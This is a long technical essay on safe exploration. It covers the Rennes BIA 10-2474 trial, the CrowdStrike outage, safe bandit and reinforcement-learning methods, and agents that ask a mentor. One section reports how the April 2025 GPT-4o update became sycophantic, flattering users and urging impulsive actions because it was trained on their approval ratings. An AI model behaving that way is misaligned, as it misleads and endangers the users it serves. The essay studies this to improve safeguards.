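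The French medicines agency, ANSM, appointed a committee of experts to investigate. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) puts the first dose, 0.25 mg, at about 1/400 of the highest dose that animal tests suggested would be harmless. Of the 90 volunteers who took the drug, 48 took a single dose of up to 100 mg, 12 took 40 mg in a study of how food affects the drug, and 30 took it daily, with ten days planned for each group. Successive groups took daily doses of 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 50 mg.

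The six people on 50 mg started on 6 January. On the evening of 10 January, after the fifth dose, one of them went into hospital. At 8 the next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. It then stopped the trial, but four of those five also developed neurological symptoms. The first volunteer died. Of those four, two still had symptoms, including memory problems, when they left hospital, and two recovered without apparent lasting damage.

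| What the volunteers took | Total dose | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg once | 100 mg | None in 6 people |
| 20 mg a day for 10 days | 200 mg | None in 6 people |
| 50 mg a day for 5 or 6 days | 250–300 mg | Neurological symptoms in 5 of 6, one of whom died |

The committee concluded that the drug had probably built up in the brain and attached to molecules other than its target. At higher doses the body seemed to clear the drug more slowly, so each extra milligram raised the level in the blood by more than the one before. In some people on 50 mg, that level was still rising at the fifth and sixth doses.

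Biotrial monitored side effects and the drug's level in the blood, but it hadn't planned interviews or cognitive tests to look for changes in thinking or behaviour. This surprised the committee because the drug acts on the brain. Two people on 10 mg had experienced blurred vision twice, for 10 to 30 minutes. The trial's monitoring committee didn't think this was relevant, and nobody on a higher dose reported it.

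Measurements of the enzyme were a better warning. Animal data had suggested that blocking the enzyme completely in a person would take 10 to 40 mg, but 5 mg blocked almost all of it in the volunteers. People taking 50 mg were therefore getting about ten times the dose needed for the intended effect. The extra drug couldn't block the enzyme any further, but it could reach other molecules. The committee thought Bial and Biotrial should have revised the plan once they had these results.

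The largest relative increase in dose came near the end. The daily dose had doubled at each earlier step, but the step from 20 to 50 mg multiplied it by 2.5. When the team chose 50 mg, it had blood measurements only up to the 10 mg group. Measurements from the 20 mg group would have shown the first signs that blood levels of the drug were rising faster than the dose.

### The sixth dose

*Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), a report by two French government inspectors, examined the decision to continue dosing. The first volunteer had been in hospital for more than ten hours when the other five took their sixth dose. Biotrial hadn't asked how the volunteer was doing. If it had, it would have learned that the volunteer's condition had worsened in the early morning.

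The inspectors called this a major failing and found two more. Biotrial didn't tell the other five participants what had happened or ask whether they still wanted to take part. Bial and Biotrial also waited until 14 January, three days after the last dose, to inform the health authority.

The official accounts disagree about whether Biotrial suspected the drug that night. The inspectors say it had accepted that the drug might be responsible, while ANSM's committee inferred from the continued dosing that it had not. The inspectors' version is more damaging, since it means Biotrial gave five people another dose of a drug it already suspected. It's not clear how much harm this sixth dose did, and the volunteer who died had taken only five.

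The trial's written rules were little help. They required the team to stop raising the dose if at least half the group had "severe" side effects, meaning ones that prevented daily activities. Each group of eight included two people on placebo, so this meant four of the six people taking the drug. The rules set no such threshold for "serious" side effects, which put someone in hospital or threaten their life, and included no criteria for stopping dosing within a group.

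Yet both inquiries found that the plan had complied with the regulations. The committee criticised Bial and Biotrial for following the rules without enough regard for pharmacology or common sense.

Under the European guideline, trial teams should now set a maximum exposure in advance. For healthy volunteers, it should generally stay within the range that produces the drug's intended effect, and teams should consider the point at which the drug has fully blocked its target. The guideline recommends smaller steps where the response is steep or blood levels rise faster than the dose. It also lists the stopping rules and the interval between participants in the same group as key parts of the design. A team can still exceed the effective range with a scientific justification, so the protection this limit gives depends heavily on how closely regulators examine that justification.

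### GPT-4o: an update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, so even a brief fault could reach many people.

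OpenAI trains these models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

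Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also checked for dangerous answers, mostly to people trying to misuse the model. An A/B test on a small number of users tracked thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, and those users seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

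User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on approval will produce more of it, and the added flattery will then look like an improvement in an A/B test that measures approval. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Spotify's rule that every guardrail metric must pass could have stopped the update only if one of the guardrails measured sycophancy.

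OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published model specification has a section against sycophancy. But OpenAI hadn't turned that requirement into a test that could block a release.

Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good. OpenAI now says this was the wrong call, which is easy to accept in hindsight, but a company can't block every release that makes a tester uneasy. To judge how much weight the unease deserved, OpenAI would need to know how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, and its account doesn't include that figure.

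By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Going back was simpler than in the other cases, but it couldn't undo anything users had done on the model's advice. OpenAI gives no estimate of how many people were harmed, so the evidence of serious harm is much weaker here than in the two trials.

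In its 2 May account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as sycophancy and deception block a release even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to try some updates first on volunteers who had agreed to give direct feedback. These changes address the right gap, but acting on "qualitative signals" still requires someone to decide how much concern is enough to block a release.

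### CrowdStrike: machines that couldn't receive the fix

CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects computers against hackers. It runs in the innermost part of Windows, so a fault in it can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small file describing new kinds of attack to look for. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but Falcon had only 20. When it looked for the 21st, it read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed.

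CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, but it sent content configuration updates to all its customers' machines at once. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* explains that the company relied on tests it had done in March. CrowdStrike withdrew the update that caused the outage after 78 minutes. By then, about 8.5 million devices had crashed, according to a Microsoft figure in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

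Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but did little for the ones that had. They crashed each time they started, usually before they could download a corrected version. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and many machines with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. If each repair took ten minutes, 8.5 million machines would take about 1.4 million hours of work. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the file was withdrawn.

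An emergency stop is of little use if the failure can disable it. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file, but only from machines that could start and connect to the internet, which the file prevented.

CrowdStrike has since improved its tests, including automated ones for all the existing templates behind these files. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says the company has also added deployment stages and checks that a file must pass before it can move to the next stage.

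### Which safeguards would have helped?

No single safeguard would have worked in all four cases:

| Safeguard | TGN1412 | BIA 10-2474 | GPT-4o | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try it on one person or a small group, then wait | Yes | Yes, with a wait of at least five days | No, the small group liked it | Yes |
| Start lower or take smaller steps | Yes, a lower first dose | Probably | No, each change had looked fine individually | No, the file had no smaller dose |
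| Add a test for the missed harm | Yes, on human cells | Possibly, cognitive tests | Yes | Yes, try the actual file first |
| Stop sooner | No, the infusions were over | Possibly, by avoiding the sixth dose | Partly | Only for machines not yet hit |

Releasing the file to a small group first would have made the biggest difference at CrowdStrike. If the company had sent it to one in a thousand of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A few test machines in CrowdStrike's own offices might have been enough to reveal the fault. Detecting mild harm online takes a large sample, but computers failing to start is obvious without a statistical test.

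In the Rennes trial, a pause between dosing the first volunteer and the rest would have worked only if it was long enough. The single-dose part used this precaution, known as sentinel dosing, but the 50 mg group did not. If the first volunteer in that group to fall ill had started one day before the others, they would already have had four doses when the symptoms appeared, whereas a five-day head start would have meant they had none. However, one of the six volunteers never developed symptoms, so there was a one-in-six chance of choosing a sentinel who gave no warning.

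A better rule for raising the dose wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Rennes injuries. Six people had taken 20 mg a day for ten days without serious harm, and both the 3+3 rule and BOIN raise the dose after a result like that. The 3+3 rule would at least have started with three people at 50 mg instead of six. A Lipschitz bound wouldn't have helped much either if the team had estimated it from the lower doses, where nothing serious had happened and the risk looked flat.

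The enzyme measurements gave the useful warning, but they didn't count as a safety outcome. A rule against going far beyond the dose that fully blocks the enzyme would have ended the trial well before 50 mg, without an injury to trigger it. Such a rule works only when people understand what the drug is supposed to do and can measure it. It would help little if the unwanted effects began below the useful dose.

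A staged rollout could have limited how many people used the GPT-4o update, but only a test for sycophancy or more attention to the testers would have given OpenAI a reason to stop it. CrowdStrike, by contrast, needed to check its new file against a constraint it already had. Everyone there knew that crashing a customer's computer was unacceptable, so writing that down as another safety constraint would have changed nothing.

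### How often does this happen?

We can't use these four cases to estimate how often safeguards fail, because we included only cases where they did. Safeguards that work rarely make the news, such as when a trial stops after one person has a bad reaction or a faulty update reaches only the company's own staff.

*Safety and outcome of children, adolescents and young adults* covers 258 enrolments in phase I and II cancer drug trials at one centre over nine years. In the phase I trials, 55% of enrolments involved a grade 3 side effect and 27% a grade 4 one, the most severe grade short of death. Only 8% involved a dose-limiting toxicity. Across both phases, two patients died from drug toxicity, about 0.8% of enrolments.

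So serious side effects are common in these trials even when the safeguards have not failed. But the patients already had cancer, and many of the worst side effects were on the blood, as doctors expect with cancer drugs. The figures also come from young patients at a single centre. We can learn very little from them about healthy volunteers, who have no disease to treat and whose risk should be far lower.

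*EMA publishes the revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017), by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, says that participants in first-in-human trials have come to serious harm "only on very rare occasions", but gives no figure. The French inspectors knew of no accident as serious between those in London in 2006 and Rennes in 2016. Two such accidents in ten years would be one per 1,000 trials if there had been 2,000 first-in-human trials in that time, and one per 10,000 if there had been 20,000.

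Of the 90 volunteers who took BIA 10-2474, five (about 6%) developed serious neurological symptoms. All five were among the six people on the highest daily dose, 50 mg, so even an accurate average across all 90 would have understated the risk to that group.

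## Can a learner explore safely without being told what is unsafe?

Each of the three fields starts with a good deal of knowledge about harm:

| Given in advance | Safe Bayesian optimisation | Dose escalation | Online experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured harm | A safety score for every trial, such as distance to an obstacle | Dose-limiting toxicities, by a fixed definition | Guardrail metrics, such as the crash rate |
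| A threshold | A number the score must not fall below | Usually a target rate, such as 30% | A margin relative to the old version |
| A safe start | A setting known to be safe | A low dose inferred from animals or cells | The existing version |
| A rule linking nearby actions | A kernel, with a norm or a Lipschitz bound | Toxicity rises with dose | None |
| An observation window | The length of one trial | Often 28 days | Days to several weeks |
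| A way to stop | Usually none during a trial; GoSafe adds a backup | Stop dosing, though the drug stays in the body | Switch the feature off |

Online experiments manage without a linking rule because a company tests a new version on users instead of certifying it beforehand.

Losing the threshold, the safe start or the linking rule matters much more than losing the ability to stop a trial or having too short an observation window. SafeOpt already assumes that nobody can interrupt a trial, so its theorem still holds if there is no way to stop one, but GoSafe would lose its means of crossing unsafe gaps and an online platform would lose its main protection. If the observation window is too short, the guarantees still hold, but only for harm that appears within it.

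### Judging total reward against a baseline

A company may not know what level of revenue is dangerously low, but it usually knows what its present website earns. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) uses those earnings as the standard. Its example is a fictional firm that wants an algorithm to choose its landing page content but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point.

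The learner keeps a budget, which is what it has earned so far minus the least it was allowed to earn:

Zₜ = (expected reward of every action so far, added up) − (1 − α)tμ₀

Here t is the number of rounds, μ₀ is the baseline's expected reward per round and α is the fraction of that reward the firm can tolerate losing. The budget must never fall below zero. With α at 10%, each baseline round adds 0.1μ₀. An exploratory round that earns nothing subtracts 0.9μ₀, so it takes nine baseline rounds to offset one such trial.

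A simple algorithm called BudgetFirst plays the baseline until the budget covers the most that an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose over the whole run, then switches to that algorithm. Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts exploring as soon as the budget covers one trial. In each round, it finds the action whose reward could plausibly be the highest and makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget after taking that action. If the estimate is negative, it plays the baseline instead.

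Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and a single alternative would earn 0.8. The learner has to count the alternative as worth zero until it has evidence that it is worth more. With the paper's simpler confidence formula, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a 5% failure probability, that takes about 45 trials, and the learner needs about 400 baseline rounds to build up the budget for them. After about 330 trials, the pessimistic estimate reaches 0.45, or 90% of the baseline, and further trials no longer use up any budget. The learner also revalues its earlier trials at the new estimate, which restores much of the budget they used.

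Wu and colleagues compare the algorithms by their regret, the reward a learner misses by not taking the best action from the start. Ignoring constants, BudgetFirst multiplies the ordinary regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in this example, while Conservative UCB only adds a term to it. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid that added term, even if the constraint applies only at the end of the run.

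All this assumes that no action earns less than zero. If one bad round could lose ten times what the baseline earns in a round, a trial could use up 10.9μ₀ of surplus reward, which would take 109 baseline rounds to build up. If the possible loss had no limit, no number of baseline rounds would be enough. The learner can do without an absolute threshold, but it still needs to know how bad an untried action can be.

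*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to problems where the best action depends on the circumstances, such as who is visiting the page. It also covers the case where the baseline's reward is unknown and the learner estimates it from all its data, including the baseline rounds. Wu and colleagues' main constraint applies to expected reward, so bad luck can still push the firm's actual takings below 90%. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives, though it assumes that the baseline's reward is known and constant.

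*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is stricter and requires every action to earn a set fraction of the baseline's reward. This suits patients better, because one patient's good result can't make up for another's injury. But playing the baseline for 90 rounds then no longer lets the learner risk a bad result, so it needs some other reason to believe that an untried action is good enough. The paper assumes that reward is a linear function of an action's known features, so the learner again relies on a rule linking one action to another.

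### Estimating what the standard drug would have done

The baseline differs between patients, so Avery and colleagues make a cautious estimate of how each one would have done on the standard drug.

One method splits the records of the standard treatment into two parts. It uses one part to train a model that predicts how a given patient would do on the standard drug, and the other to measure how far off the model's predictions are. Suppose the model predicts that the standard drug would lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, and in 99% of the second set of records the real result beat the prediction by no more than 9. The method then assumes that the standard drug might have lowered this patient's blood pressure by 21 points. If the investigators accept a result up to 5 points worse, the new drug has to lower it by at least 16.

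A new drug that lowered this patient's pressure by 12 points would count as a violation, even though the old drug was expected to lower it by the same amount. The method therefore errs on the side of caution, especially when patients are less predictable.

The upper figure will be too low 1% of the time, which counts towards the permitted violation rate. To keep violations at 5% overall, the learner has to aim for about 4%, or about 1% if one constraint contains four such estimates. In Avery and colleagues' blood-pressure example, the permitted rate is only 1%, so an estimate that fails 1% of the time would leave no allowance for other violations. An estimate that fails 0.5% of the time would work, but the method needs at least 199 patients in the second set of records to produce one.

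Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction and on film ratings, with a permitted violation rate of 10% and ten runs of each experiment. The method's violation rate stayed below 10%, while that of an ordinary Bayesian optimiser went far above it. Only a few of the violations the method counted were real. When the tolerance was small, the learner often fell back on the standard treatment and so found worse solutions.

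The proof assumes that the old records, after reweighting, resemble the new patients. In tests with the wrong weights, the guarantee failed. Reweighting by age can't help if patients at the new hospital are sicker in a way that nobody recorded. If the population changes gradually, the method gives the standard treatment at every other step to keep its records up to date, so half the patients provide no information about new treatments.

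The method replaces only the threshold. The learner still starts from standard care and still corrects its model of the new treatment with the conformal approach, by counting violations after they happen. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate isn't enough for most medical uses. They are right, because the rate doesn't measure how severe each violation is.

### Limiting the harm that actually happens

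Many of the methods that check every action do so by limiting its expected harm. This gives patients weak protection if toxicity varies a lot between them, because a dose whose average toxicity is exactly at the limit will put about half of them over it.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the toxicity that each patient actually experiences. In their model, toxicity is g(a) × (c + noise), where a is the dose and c is the patient's expected toxicity at the full dose. The function g rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose. The learner may give a dose only if

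g(a) × (c + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where κ measures the noise, τ is the threshold and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For example, let c and τ both be 0.8, κ be 0.3 and δ be 1%. A rule about expected toxicity would allow the full dose. This rule allows only a dose with g(a) of about 0.47, and if the noise follows a normal distribution, about 0.1% of such patients would exceed the threshold. The real learner doesn't know c, so it uses a pessimistic estimate based on the patient's characteristics and earlier results.

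In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds, or about twice per run. An algorithm that limits expected cost did so in 13% to 24% of rounds. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the two algorithms have different goals, so the gap mostly shows how weak a guarantee an expected-cost limit provides. The simulated data also came from the model that the new algorithm assumes. Another test used NASA's records of ageing batteries, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the harm. But Dragazis and Pacchiano first fitted their model to about half the records and treated the fitted model as the truth, and they report regret for this test, not violations. Neither experiment shows how the algorithm performs when its model is wrong.

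The algorithm doesn't need a separate safe starting point, because a dose of zero does no harm under the model and the known limits on noise and toxicity are enough to certify a range of small doses above zero as safe. The safe start in effect comes from the curve g, which the user provides.

An error in that curve can be dangerous. Suppose the user believes that toxicity is proportional to dose, but it grows with the square of the dose. At a fifth of the full dose, patients experience 1/25 of the full dose's toxicity. The learner divides this by 1/5 and concludes that the full dose is only a fifth as toxic as it really is. Testing more patients at the low dose would make the learner more confident in the wrong estimate.

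### Why no amount of data can certify an untried action

Now suppose the learner has a safe starting point but no linking rule. It knows that one action is safe and hasn't tried the other nine.

If a learner knows only that one of its ten actions is safe, the other nine could all be safe or all be unsafe. It sees the same data in both cases until it tries one of the nine, so its chance of ever trying one is the same in both. If that chance is 30%, the learner has a 30% chance of a violation when the nine are unsafe. A learner that keeps the chance of a violation below 1% in every possible case must therefore have less than a 1% chance of ever trying anything new, even when every action is safe.

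Even a million results from the known action wouldn't help the learner tell the two worlds apart, because those results would be equally likely in both. Without a safe starting point, even the first action could be unsafe, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

A linking rule helps by excluding some of the dangerous worlds. In the earlier SafeOpt example, the outcome at x = 2 was at least 1.5 and could change by at most 1 per unit, which excludes every world where the outcome at x = 3 is negative. The assumption that toxicity rises with dose excludes much less. If 20 mg is safe, so is 10 mg, but 40 mg may still be deadly.

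### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues give a short proof that a learner which explores enough ends up destroyed or incapacitated. This is a problem for a designer who gives up on certainty and hopes that such a learner will do well in the end.

Suppose an agent must eventually perform as well as possible in any environment that a computer could simulate, and it has pressed a certain button seven times without benefit. One of those environments matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in it the eighth press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent can't rule this environment out, so it has to press the button again. The same reasoning applies after every later press. It also applies to any sequence of actions, provided the situation in which the agent could start it keeps recurring.

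If one of those sequences has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further attempts. The agent can escape this only if the opportunity to destroy itself disappears, which Cohen and colleagues count as incapacitation. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and realising that he might be missing out because he never tested it.

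An agent that weighs the probabilities can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, if that moment ever comes. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that moment never coming. After a failed test at step 100, it puts the chance that the second button will ever give a reward at about 1 in 103, too low to justify giving up 0.5 to test it again. If the button starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable given their theorem, and that seems right.

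Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. When Mentee chooses for itself, it takes the action that looks best on current evidence. They prove that the probability of letting the mentor choose falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

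Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid in which about a fifth of the squares were traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it scored higher than both the mentor and three agents built to explore until they were optimal, which fell into traps. The theorem doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because it can still misjudge an action that it takes without asking the mentor. The full version of Mentee considers every environment a computer could simulate, so the experiment had to use a much simpler version.

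### Asking instead of trying

Plaut and colleagues (2024) also remove the learner's measurements of harm. In each of a series of cases, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner never finds out how risky its own choices were. The researchers point out that people see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how probable it was.

The objective is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run minus the learner's. If the mentor's chance is 99% and the learner's is 96%, the regret is 3 percentage points.

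The learner has to reuse the mentor's answers to avoid asking every time. The paper assumes "local generalisation", meaning that applying the mentor's answer from one case to another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the cases. This resembles SafeOpt's Lipschitz bound, except that the learner doesn't need to know L.

With this assumption, any learner whose questions to the mentor become rare can still, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

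Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 kinds of case, evenly spaced on a scale from 0 to 1, with L equal to 1. There are two possible actions, and for each kind the mentor's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The wrong action carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, which is small enough to satisfy local generalisation. The learner meets each kind 100 times but asks the mentor about only 1,000 kinds. It has to guess for the other 9,000 and gets about half of them wrong, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e⁻⁴⁵, or practically zero.

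Ten thousand questions would have solved this problem, but a longer run can contain more kinds of case, closer together. Each mistake is then less risky, but there are many more of them. To be safe in every such run, the learner has to keep asking questions at a rate that does not shrink towards zero.

### When the questions can become rare

That example is difficult because the mentor's choices follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that a learner could master in an ordinary problem without catastrophes, both the regret and the share of cases that need a question can fall to zero as the run gets longer.

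Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose blood test is above some cut-off between 0 and 1. The learner knows there is a single cut-off, but not where it is. Once the doctor has treated a patient at 0.62 and declined to treat one at 0.58, the learner needs to ask only about patients whose results fall between those two. A learner that asks whenever it is in doubt always does what the doctor would have done. If results are spread evenly over the range and the cut-off is near the middle, it will ask roughly nine questions in the first 100 cases and only about 27 in the first million.

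The even spread matters because an opponent who could choose the patients could place every one of them inside the remaining gap, and the learner would have to keep asking. The Littlestone dimension measures how hard a class of rules is to learn against such an opponent, and it is infinite for cut-offs. The theorem therefore also covers classes, such as cut-offs, that have a finite VC dimension, a less demanding measure of complexity, as long as the cases aren't too concentrated in any small part of the range.

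Knowing the class of rules is substantial prior knowledge. Suppose the doctor also withholds the drug above 0.95, where it becomes dangerous. A learner that assumed a single cut-off would treat those patients without asking. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm partly guards against this by also asking about cases unlike those it has asked about before, but the theorem covers only rules in the class.

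The extra risk vanishes in the long run, but without knowing L, nobody can calculate how large it will be after 1,000 cases, which a hospital would want to know before starting.

### Adding reward and irreversible change

Avoiding catastrophe can be easy if the learner doesn't have to achieve anything. In the 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues also require the learner to earn high reward. Actions in their setting can permanently change what happens next, the learner never gets a fresh start, and there are unlimited possible situations.

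The definition of regret matters because a trapped learner can look perfect if the comparison starts from inside the trap. The extension starts the mentor and the learner in the same place, lets each follow its own path, and compares their total rewards. If the learner falls into a trap early, it loses reward at every later step, and its regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. The paper proves that regret grows more slowly than that, so the probability of such a fall must shrink towards zero as runs get longer. The number of questions the learner asks also grows more slowly than the number of steps.

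As the paper suggests, this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and gradually stop needing help in an unknown environment with irreversible mistakes. The guaranteed improvement is discouragingly slow, though. If each situation is described by n numbers, the bound on regret after T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the bound on average regret per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving that average bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10, as it would be with ten measurements per patient. A real learner may do much better than its worst-case bound, but the bound guarantees little about a hospital's first thousand patients.

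### Is there a mentor to ask?

These results measure the learner against its mentor, so the standard is low if the mentor is poor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each case, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 cases without one, and a learner that does equally well has no regret.

The mentor must also be consistent and available, because Plaut and colleagues assume that it follows a fixed policy and answers before the learner acts. Two doctors on different shifts may disagree, and there would then be no single rule for the learner to find. Answering the 27 questions in the cut-off example would take little work, but at five minutes a question, the 10,000 kinds of case would take more than 800 hours.

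Safety also depends on whether the learner asks the mentor for a demonstration or for approval. In these models the mentor demonstrates an action, but in practice people often approve or reject a plan that someone else has proposed. Cohen and colleagues argue that approval is less safe in complicated environments. A mentor may never take some dangerous sequence of actions, because it is strange and complicated, yet fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it. In the Rennes trial, the monitoring committee was responsible for judging warning signs, and it decided that two volunteers' blurred vision wasn't relevant. A learner that had asked the committee for permission to continue would probably have received it.

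Demonstration also has a limit, because a learner can't copy what the mentor never does. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy showed in 2019 that a learner can eventually match the best possible policy even with a mediocre mentor, if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result applies only when the number of situations is finite, and the mentor has to do the exploring. A doctor who has treated thousands of people with an established drug can be this kind of mentor. But if nobody has taken more than 20 mg of a new drug, no doctor can demonstrate that 40 mg is safe, and a patient still has to be the first to take it.

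## Do these methods carry over to AI agents acting on live systems?

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. Most of the methods so far treat each intervention as a separate trial, such as one dose for one patient. Applying them to agents requires a definition of safety that covers a whole sequence of actions.

### Safety over a whole sequence

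Reinforcement learning usually provides that definition with a constrained Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state after taking a given action in a given state. Every step also has a reward and one or more costs. With a single cost, the learner looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

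Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, d is the safety threshold, and E is the average over many runs. For a delivery robot, the reward could be progress towards the destination, and the cost could be 1 for each collision. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant about the past.

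A limit on average harm can permit a lot of harm in some runs. Suppose a robot's fast route causes two collisions on average, its slow route causes none, and the limit is an average of one. The robot can meet the limit by tossing a coin to choose its route, but half its runs would then average two collisions. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy in this framework may have to be random.

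Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. They use a barrier function, which gives each state a danger score. If the score is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state, and if it rises by no more than c per step on average, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

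(η + cT)/ν

With η = 0.01, ν = 1 and c = 0.0005, the limit is 6% for 100 steps but 51% for 1,000. Majumdar and colleagues learned the barrier from the agent's own exploration and tested the method in simulation.

Many algorithms for these problems penalise each unit of whatever the safety threshold limits. They raise the penalty when the policy exceeds the threshold and lower it when the policy is below it. This can eventually find a good policy, but the learner discovers that the penalty is too low by breaking the constraint.

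### ActSafe: cautious about harm, curious about everything else

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) presents ActSafe, an algorithm designed to satisfy the constraint in every episode, including the first. An episode is one run of fixed length, after which the system returns to its starting state. ActSafe resembles SafeOpt, but its safe set contains whole policies instead of single actions. It is given the reward and cost of every state and action, but not the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state.

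ActSafe uses a Gaussian process to predict the next state and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It treats any dynamics within the resulting band as plausible, and accepts a policy only if the expected safety cost would stay within the limit under the worst plausible dynamics. To learn more about the system, it then picks the accepted policy that could, under some plausible dynamics, pass through the states where its predictions are most uncertain.

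Suppose a car's model predicts that at full speed on a wet bend it will slide by up to 2 metres, and there is a wall 1.5 metres away. ActSafe rules out full speed. At half speed the worst predicted slide is 0.5 metres, so the car may take the bend, and ActSafe chooses the bend over a straight road where the model can already predict the outcome. The measurements from the bend then improve the model's predictions for slightly higher speeds. After a set number of exploratory episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward.

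Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ActSafe keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. They also prove that it ends up close to the best policy it could reach safely. Like SafeOpt's guarantees, these depend on a safe starting policy, Lipschitz bounds and an upper limit on the RKHS norm. The second guarantee is a problem for long episodes. The number of exploratory episodes it requires grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many.

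In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety penalties. A version that relied on the model's average prediction and an exploration algorithm with no safety constraint both incurred them. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

The team then tested ActSafe on simulated robots that learn from camera images, with a set of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. ActSafe broke the constraint much less than the earlier methods. But every method first got 200,000 practice steps, under 5% of the data, in which violations didn't count. That is reasonable for a robot that can practise under supervision, but on a live system it would mean 200,000 unprotected interventions.

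### Two tests on a real race car

Two methods published in 2026 learned on a real remote-controlled race car, choosing an action 60 times a second to drive it around tyres to a goal.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy from a simulator. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, a car with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4 may take an action whose pessimistic estimate is 5, but not one whose estimate is 7. In five repeats of the car experiment, the car ended with roughly twice the cautious policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout.

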